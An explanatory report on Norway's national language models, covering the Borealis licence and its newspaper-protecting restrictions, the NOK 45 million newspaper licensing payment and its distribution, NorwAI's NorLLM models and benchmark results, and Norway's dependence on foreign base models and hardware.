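The National Library of Norway's *NB-License* (2026) sets the conditions for using the finished models. It is based on Apache 2.0, the licence that the Oslo group uses, and lets anyone use, change and sell the models free of charge. A company could build a planning assistant on Borealis and sell it to municipalities, for instance. Two added restrictions protect the newspapers:

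- Users must not intentionally recreate material from the training data.
- Without a separate agreement with the copyright holders, they must not provide services whose main purpose is to replace access to the licensed newspapers, for example by summarising them.

A start-up therefore could not use Borealis to sell a daily digest that lets readers do without a subscription. Anyone who passes on a model must pass on the restrictions too. The restrictions also apply to models that developers train on Borealis's output to perform similarly.

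Because of these restrictions, the Library does not call the licence open source. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the usual definition, requires that a licence allow use in every field, including competing news services. For most businesses the difference is small. But a developer who wants to combine Borealis with other software and release the result under an ordinary open-source licence cannot drop the restrictions.

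Clause 7 of the agreement exempts publishers from the ban on replacement services as long as they have not withdrawn their works. The contract gives no reason, but the ban exists to protect these publishers, and it would make little sense to stop them from building news services with a model trained on their own text. The exemption also rewards them for not withdrawing. As worded, it is not limited to a publisher's own titles, so a large media group could offer a service that competes with a small rival's paper without breaching the licence. Copyright law would still restrict what the group could copy.

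### What NOK 45 million buys

*borealis2-26b-a4b-preview*, the description NbAiLab published with Borealis 2, lists 3,541,220,733 words of newspaper text before repetition. Dividing NOK 45 million by this number gives about NOK 0.013 per word for one year. At that rate, a 500-word article would earn a little over NOK 6, which the publisher and the journalists would share.

This figure gives a sense of scale, but the parties agreed on a lump sum, not a price per word. The sum stays the same however many models the Library trains and however much of the text it uses. If the Library trained on 9.0 billion words, the size of Mímir's newspaper collection, the price per word would fall to 0.5 øre. The figure also doesn't measure the text's value for training a model or what publishers might lose to AI services. Børset acknowledged that it had been hard to find the right level because nobody had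 made such an agreement before.

At the same rate, an 80,000-word novel would earn about NOK 1,000 a year. Den norske Forfatterforening's *Årsmelding 2025-2026* (2026) mentions a much larger sum, about $3,000 per work, from a settlement between authors and the American AI company Anthropic. But that was a one-off payment for downloading pirated copies, not for training on them, so it isn't a market price for training either. The library lending payment is perhaps a better comparison, since authors chose it themselves. It came to NOK 167.6 million in 2025, nearly four times the newspaper fee.

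### How the newspapers divide the money

Digi.no's *Rekordutbetaling til norske forfattere og utgivere* reports that Kopinor counted the NOK 45 million in its record payout of NOK 263 million to Norwegian rights holders in September 2026. On 18 November 2026, MBL announced in *Nå skal språkmodell-millionene deles ut!* that the money for newspapers was ready.

Half of the money goes to publishers and half to journalists who write. After setting aside sums for freelancers and the news agency NTB, the scheme divides the money among the companies whose newspapers are in the Library's collection. The writers at each company then share their part equally, whether or not they belong to the union. Photographers and video journalists get nothing, since the models train only on text.

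Greger reports that about NOK 450,000 would go to *Aftenposten*, one of the largest newspapers. Tryggestad expected a typical journalist to get NOK 2,000 to 4,000. Staff at some small local papers would get more, up to nearly NOK 10,000, because fewer people share the money. MBL and the union did not disclose what each company receives.

Equal shares are cheap to administer but only loosely reflect whose work the Library used. The text stops at the end of 2024, but the payments described go mainly to current staff, so a new reporter may receive as much as a colleague who has written for the paper for 30 years. Tryggestad replies that individual payments would require dedicated staff and use up millions of kroner, which is a strong argument when typical payments are this small.

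### Why the agreement leaves out books

The newspaper agreement lists associations of authors, book publishers, composers and photographers, although clause 2 limits it to newspapers and it covers neither music nor pictures. They are listed because Kopinor signs on behalf of all 23 of its member associations. Kopinor's *Bokhylla-avtalen (fra 2024)* (2024) opens with the same list.

Negotiations over books were behind those over newspapers from the start. The Norwegian Authors' Union did not give Kopinor a mandate to negotiate until its annual meeting in 2025, and talks were still under way when the Library signed the newspaper agreement that December. The two sides had finished negotiating by October 2026, but the government's budget proposal for 2027, presented on 7 October, included money for the second year of the newspaper agreement and none for books.

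Kopinor and its co-signatories called it rather pointless for the government to stop funding its own project halfway. They reminded the culture minister, Lubna Jaffery, that a year earlier she had promised a faster pace. They didn't report the government's reason for the decision or a price for the book agreement. Mímir's results would be a reason for the government to pay for newspapers first, though the project's tests measured the contribution of books poorly.

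The Norwegian Authors' Union has a second proposal that does not depend on Mímir. It wants the state to set aside money each year, through Arts Council Norway, to protect Norwegian language and artists from the harmful effects of generative AI. One such effect would be cheap machine-made books pushing others out of the market. Payment for training compensates authors for the use of their books, which raises the question of how useful the books were. The annual support would instead compensate for competition, so novelists would have a claim to it even if novels did not improve a model's test scores.

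### How well the agreement protects rights holders

Under clause 24, the end of the agreement does not affect models that the Library has already trained and shared. If the state stopped paying in 2028, the public could still use Borealis indefinitely. If a publisher withdraws earlier, the withdrawal also applies only to future training.

The reply is that nobody could recall the downloaded copies anyway, and that companies would not build services on a model they might lose. A model's knowledge of news and facts also goes out of date, so the Library will need new text and a new agreement to keep it current. But a model's command of Norwegian should last much longer. If the Library mainly wants good Norwegian, publishers may have less to bargain with in 2028 than they did in 2025.

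A change in the law could further weaken rights holders' position. Kultur- og likestillingsdepartementet's *Endringer i åndsverkloven mv*, a bill from the 2025–2026 session, would implement the EU's digital single market directive. Article 4 of the directive allows anyone to mine text and data they have lawful access to, unless rights holders opt out. GramArt (2026), a musicians' organisation, objects that this abandons the principle of asking permission first and that there is no practical way to opt out. It wants a right to fair payment that nobody can waive.

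If the bill becomes law, developers could argue that they do not have to pay for text whose owners have not opted out. Large publishers can opt out and offer a licence instead, which individual authors would find harder. The directive's separate exception for research would not replace the newspaper agreement. Norges Fotografforbund, the photographers' association, welcomed the ministry's clarification that nobody may publish the results of such mining or use them for other purposes.

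Enforcing the NB-License is also difficult. Clause 12 requires the Library to monitor breaches, warn offenders and, if necessary, end their licence. Rights holders can also take action. But anyone can download the weights and run them on a private computer, where neither the Library nor a publisher can see what the user asks for. The ban on recreating training text applies only to intentional copying, and intent is even harder to prove.

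A commercial news service is easier to spot because it needs customers. It would also need recent articles, which Borealis was not trained on and which copyright law protects separately. The ban's greater weakness is that a competitor can choose another model. Even a user who loses the right to use Borealis can still use the model it was built from, under that model's original licence. The ban therefore stops a publicly funded model from being used to compete with the newspapers, but it does not protect them from competitors using other AI models.

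Clause 11 conflicts with the agreement's preamble, in which the parties describe AI from global technology companies as "largely based on unlawful use of copyrighted works". The clause leaves aside whatever the Library's starting models were trained on, and Borealis 2 starts from Google's Gemma 4. The agreement provides payment for the newspaper text that the Library adds, but not for any protected text that Google may have used before.

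In the Library's defence, it cannot license text on Google's behalf, and the clause does not waive anyone's claims against Google. Training from scratch would avoid the problem, but Mímir's results suggest that the model would probably be weaker. The Library also lists the number of words it used from each source, which partly meets the journalists' demand for transparency. But it cannot do the same for Gemma's training, so the government's description of these models as ethically grounded is justified only for the text that the Library added.

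## NorwAI, Borealis and independence from foreign companies

Norway pays for newspaper text and uses it to further train a model from Google. Supporters of national models want the country to depend less on foreign companies, and by that standard the models of 2026 are a partial success. Norwegian institutions choose the text they add, influence how the assistant behaves and let users run it on their own machines, but they still rely on foreign companies for the starting models and the hardware.

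### The arguments for and against national models

Sven Størmer Thaulow, then Schibsted's chief data and technology officer, put the case for a national model to Norwegian media executives in Bergen on 10 May 2023. NorwAI's *We need a Norwegian language model* reports his three reasons:

- **Quality:** A model trained on large amounts of Norwegian would write it better. He estimated that Norwegian made up only 0.36% of ChatGPT's training text.
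- **Control:** AI was becoming a global contest in industrial policy, and Norway could not take access to the technology for granted.
- **Culture:** Children were using ChatGPT almost as a personal textbook. Norwegian society had always controlled its school textbooks, and he wanted similar control over what language models tell children.

NorwAI, which Thaulow chaired at the time, likewise argues that Norway needs control over models built on Norwegian data and values. Brygfjeld at the National Library also warns of a political risk, citing how the Chinese service DeepSeek covers Chinese political issues. The Library also stresses that an organisation can run a small model on its own equipment, so it does not have to send sensitive data elsewhere.

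As director of the Language Council (Språkrådet), Åse Wetås also warned that AI-generated text makes word choice, syntax and style more uniform and brings in anglicisms, according to *Norskutviklede språkmodeller* (Meese, 2026). By August 2026 she was national librarian, according to *Norsk KI-modell skal slåss mot tek-gigantene* (Aas and Larsen, 2026).

The case against national models is that international models already write good enough Norwegian, and that a small country's models will always lag behind. Supporters of national models concede parts of this. Schibsted (2023) acknowledged that ChatGPT seemed to work quite well in the Scandinavian languages. Jon Atle Gulla, NorwAI's director, reports that several organisations found that the centre's models generally could not replace the large international ones. He writes in *Large Language Models in 2025 and Beyond* that replacing them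 was never the intention. But Schibsted had presented the project in 2023 as a local alternative to ChatGPT, so the ambition seems to have shrunk.

The Research Council of Norway turned down a proposed National Centre for Language Models, and none of the six AI research centres it chose in 2025 has language models as its main field. The Council was judging one application, so the rejection does not mean it considers foreign models sufficient. The Library, NTNU and the University of Oslo have since formed a cluster, Språkmodellklynge Norge, to continue the research.

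In a 2025 test by the Language Council, the University of Oslo's models wrote Bokmål and Nynorsk at least as well as the large international models, according to *Norden sammen for bedre språkmodeller* by Teigland (2026), now the council's acting director. This result concerns writing, but helping someone with a tax problem or a program also requires knowledge and reasoning.

### NorLLM

Thaulow asked the media companies in Bergen to join NorwAI as associate partners and contribute text, initially mainly for research. Joining would be free, and he suggested that they might one day become part owners of a commercial service. Schibsted called the response overwhelmingly positive.

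NorGPT-23B, which NorwAI was finishing that spring, was the most independent model it has made. The centre trained all 23 billion parameters from scratch, which took three months on NTNU's Idun cluster. But the corpus held only 25 billion tokens, about one per parameter. By the rule of thumb that the Oslo group cites, that is enough for a model of roughly one billion parameters.

Gulla and colleagues found mixed results when they compared NorGPT-23B with the Library's NB-GPT-J-6B, a warm-started model about a quarter of its size. NorGPT-23B answered 63.2% of yes-or-no questions correctly, against 56.7% for NB-GPT-J-6B. On news summaries, NorGPT-23B scored 21.1 on a measure of overlap with a reference summary, while NB-GPT-J-6B and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 both scored 24.3.

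In 2024 NorwAI began using warm starts from Meta's Llama 2 and two Mistral AI models, Mistral 7B and Mixtral 8x7B. Mixtral has 47 billion parameters divided among eight "experts", and uses only two of them for each token, which saves computing. NorwAI also trained a model with Mistral 7B's design from scratch. This took about 5,100 processor-hours, compared with 4,600 for the warm start. The warm start therefore saved NorwAI little computing, and its advantage came from Mistral AI's earlier training.

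The newest model that Gulla and colleagues describe, NorwAI-Magistral-24B from 2025, is based on Mistral AI's reasoning model Magistral. It can answer directly or reason first, briefly or at length. The corpus grew with each generation, as these figures in billions of tokens show.

| Corpus | Total | Web crawls | National Library | Media partners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 25.0 | 20.41 | 3.38 | 1.08 |
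| 2024 | 51.15 | 36.00 | 9.45 | 2.22 |
| 2025 | 88.45 | 51.78 | 21.88 | 5.76 |

The partners (Schibsted, its newspaper VG, and NRK) supplied over five times as much text in 2025 as in 2023. Their share of the corpus rose only from about 4% to 6.5%, because the rest of the corpus also grew. Web crawls still provide well over half of the text. Nynorsk rose from 1.1% to 5.2% of the Norwegian text.

Gulla acknowledged in April 2025 that some of the training data for the published models contained more copyrighted material than NorwAI had hoped, and he promised a new model trained on a clean dataset. Gulla and colleagues report that the share of copyrighted material has since fallen substantially, but a corpus consisting largely of web pages probably still contains some.

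NorwAI makes the models available to organisations, companies and students in the Nordic countries for research and experiments. A Norwegian municipality can therefore test NorLLM but cannot assume it may build a permanent service on it. Small organisations that could not run the models themselves asked NorwAI to host them. Gulla answered that the centre had neither the mandate nor the resources to host them permanently.

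In 2025 NorwAI shifted to specialised models for health, construction, finance and the ocean industries. Gulla reports that international models had proved too weak on Norwegian professional terminology in health-sector experiments. Construction is also a plausible choice, because laws and standards differ between countries. Gulla expected the proposed national centre to train many of the general models instead. When the Research Council rejected the centre, the Library was left as the main builder of general assistants.

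### What Norwegian training added

NorEval can be used to compare Mistral 7B with the models that Norwegian groups made from it. The table shows scores for five of NorEval's nine skills and the average of all nine. NorMistral-7B-warm and NorMistral-7B-scratch are the Oslo group's models from 2023.

| Skill | Mistral 7B | NorwAI-Mistral-7B | NorMistral-7B-warm | NorMistral-7B-scratch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
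| Norwegian language | 23.4 | 47.2 | 59.2 | 53.2 |
| Translation | 57.5 | 73.2 | 72.0 | 69.7 |
| Instruction following | 11.6 | 37.7 | 14.6 | 14.9 |
| Norwegian and world knowledge | 43.5 | 39.5 | 38.7 | 25.4 |
| Reading comprehension | 47.1 | 37.1 | 40.7 | 22.3 |
| Average, nine skills | 39.7 | 45.5 | 43.6 | 38.5 |

NorwAI's model has the highest average, and its score for Norwegian is twice Mistral 7B's, which supports Thaulow's argument about quality. But the unchanged Mistral 7B did better on knowledge and reading comprehension. Further training on Norwegian apparently made the models lose some of their existing knowledge, as in Borggren and colleagues' Swedish experiment. The knowledge score combines questions about Norway with general ones, so it does not prove that NorwAI's model has less knowledge of Norway. But it gives little support to the idea that training on Norwegian text automatically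 gives a model more of that knowledge.

NorMistral-7B-scratch is the only one of the three Norwegian models whose developers chose all the training text. Its average score was below that of Mistral 7B, mostly because it did poorly on knowledge and reading tasks. In 2023, full control of the training text meant a lower average score, at least for a group with as much text and computing power as these developers had.

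Schibsted compared summaries of 51 news articles, with one summary of each by a journalist, one by OpenAI's GPT-4 and one by NorwAI's instruction-tuned Mixtral model. Evaluators rated the summaries from 1 to 5 without knowing who or what had written them, and the NorwAI model got the highest average. Gulla and colleagues call the results preliminary. NorwAI had trained the model partly on Schibsted's own journalism, which probably helped it match the house style. The result is promising for newspapers that want summaries, but it is little evidence of how well the model does other tasks.

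The NorEval table covers only models of about 7 billion parameters, and GPT-4 came out in 2023, so neither comparison shows how far the Norwegian models are behind the leading international ones in 2026.

### Borealis

The Library released Borealis on 26 May 2026 in five sizes, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters, all based on Google's Gemma 3. Each size comes in two versions. Instruction tuning for the "full" version included about 10,000 tasks that involved writing a headline or an introduction for a newspaper article. The "open" version had the same tuning without those tasks. Neither version was pretrained on newspaper text.

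The National Library of Norway (2026) found that the full models did slightly better on some measures, and it expected larger differences only after pretraining on the newspapers. It found Borealis strongest in Norwegian language, Norwegian knowledge and following instructions. NorMistral remained very strong on some Sámi and translation tasks, and Gemma remained very strong on several general measures. The Library reported the best score from several prompt formats for each task, so everyday performance may be lower.

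The Library also shaped how the models behave through prompt baking. Developers write instructions on how the assistant should act, train the model to act that way without seeing them, and then blend the result with the earlier model at a chosen strength. The blended models usually performed slightly worse on tests than the ones before blending, which the Library accepted in return for safer behaviour. Prompt baking gives Norwegians some of the influence over values that Thaulow wanted. NorwAI has largely had to go without such work because it lacks the resources.

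On 10 August 2026 the Library launched more models, with two government ministers present, but it is unclear exactly which ones. According to Digi.no, they were the first to use newspaper text in both pretraining and fine-tuning, so they cannot simply have been the May models. Nygård-Hansen (2026), in *Norge betalte for teksten, men grunnmodellen er Googles*, calls them Borealis 2.0, but the model he says he runs on his laptop is Borealis 4B, one of the sizes released in May. Sigma2's *Norwegian language models Borealis and the compute behind it* (2026) describes a growing family that also includes transcription and Sámi models.

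The best-documented Borealis 2 model is a preview dated 21 August. It is based on Gemma 4 and has 26 billion parameters, of which it uses about 4 billion for each token. NbAiLab continued its pretraining on 35.9 billion words. Nearly four fifths of the words came from three large public collections of web pages and PDF files, and about a tenth came from newspapers.

Only 1.1 billion of those words were Nynorsk, so NbAiLab repeated the Nynorsk text ten times, which raised its share of the training text from 3% to 23%. In the newspaper portion, 318 million words of Nynorsk became 3.2 billion, almost as much as the Bokmål. Repetition gives the model more exposure to Nynorsk but no new facts or expressions, and it makes a model more likely to memorise passages. Ten repetitions is not extreme, since the Oslo group repeated its scarcest text even more often. NbAiLab published no test scores with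 the preview, so the effect is unknown. It also warned that it had not finished the safety work.

### How independent the models are

NorLLM and Borealis depend on foreign companies in similar ways. The table describes their newest documented models, but the computing and hardware entries for Borealis cover the whole model family.

| | NorLLM: Magistral-24B | Borealis 2 preview |
|---|---|---|
| Training text added in Norway | Web crawls, Library text, partners' news | Web crawls, licensed newspapers, public documents |
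| Starting model | Magistral, from Mistral AI (France) | Gemma 4, from Google (US) |
| Computing | Idun in Trondheim | Olivia in Norway and LUMI in Finland |
| Hardware | Nvidia processors (US) | Olivia: HPE system with Nvidia and AMD processors (US); reportedly Huawei storage (China) for preparing text |
| Licence | Nordic users, for research and experiments | Open to all, with restrictions that protect newspapers |

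The most important dependency on foreign companies is the starting model. Wilfred Østgulen, the Library's IT director, said at the August launch that Norway had to build on Google's models to have a chance. Teigland agrees that Norway has neither the text nor the money to build large models from scratch. Nygård-Hansen accepts that Borealis gives Norway more control over data, adaptation and use, but objects to calling this sovereignty while the underlying model is American.

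Google decides whether to release the next Gemma openly and in which sizes, but it cannot switch off a model that a hospital has already downloaded or read what the staff type into it. If Google stopped releasing Gemma openly, the Library could turn to another company's open model, as NorwAI has done, but it would have to repeat the Norwegian training. The danger is therefore that Norwegian models gradually fall behind.

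The dependency is harder to avoid when the argument for independence is cultural. Borealis 2 starts from the instruction-tuned version of Gemma 4, which Google has already trained to answer as an assistant. The Library can change that behaviour, but it cannot inspect Google's training data, so it can only look for leftover assumptions by testing the model.

Norway has more control over the computing. Sigma2 decides who may use Olivia, the country's most powerful supercomputer, which is in a data centre in a former mine. HPE (2025), the American company that built Olivia, lists 304 Nvidia chips that each combine a general processor with a graphics processor, and 504 AMD processors. Sigma2 says it is expanding Olivia in response to demand from AI developers, and Norway will need foreign suppliers for that expansion too.

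Mellor (2026), in *Norway's 2 petabytes of Huawei flash storage and LLM training*, reports that the Library uses two petabytes of the Chinese company's storage to prepare its training data. The report is based on a talk by Marius Husnes, the Library's head of IT platform, at a Huawei event in Paris. daily.dev's summary of the article, which has the same title, states that the training itself takes place on Olivia, so the storage gives Huawei no obvious control over a finished model. Using it is still awkward for a project whose supporters, such as Meese, warn against relying on American and Chinese technology giants.

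Teigland proposes that the Nordic countries develop models together, since they all have little text to train on and little market power. The Nordic Council of Ministers already funds a network for this purpose. A Nordic base model would replace dependence on Google with dependence on close neighbours, which Norway already accepts when it trains on LUMI. If the model were not as good as Gemma, Norwegian developers would gain independence from Google but have a weaker model to build on.

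### When local control matters

Some users need local control even if an international service scores higher on every test. A child welfare office that summarises case files may be unable to send them to an outside company. A hospital may need a system that keeps working when an international connection fails. Researchers who want to repeat an experiment need a model that nobody can change or withdraw. Local control matters little for tasks such as translating a tourist brochure, where the best available model is the sensible choice.

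But local control requires a downloadable model, which need not be Norwegian. The child welfare office could run Google's Gemma on its own machine and protect the files equally well. A fair test would therefore compare Borealis with a Gemma model of the same size on the office's own work. The Library's results suggest that Borealis will often do better when the task depends on good Norwegian, but may not when it depends on general ability. The Library's model also did better in Norwegian in the picture searches at Nasjonalmuseet.

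Sigma2 argues that a model refined for a well-defined field, such as health, can outperform a much larger one in that field, but that such a model first needs testing in Norwegian clinical conditions. A model could score well on general Norwegian and still not understand the abbreviations in a patient record.

Running models locally also requires suitable hardware. Gulla and colleagues recommend 24 to 32 gigabytes of graphics memory for NorwAI's 7-billion-parameter models and about 115 gigabytes or more for Mixtral. Nygård-Hansen ran Borealis 4B on an ordinary MacBook Air and was pleased with it. Organisations that need a larger model but cannot run one themselves can look for a host in Norway. NorwAI is working with the telecoms company Telenor on hosting its models, and Sigma2 lets public bodies and companies adapt and test models at its KI-fabrikken (AI Factory). These users would still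 have to trust a supplier with their data, though one in Norway.
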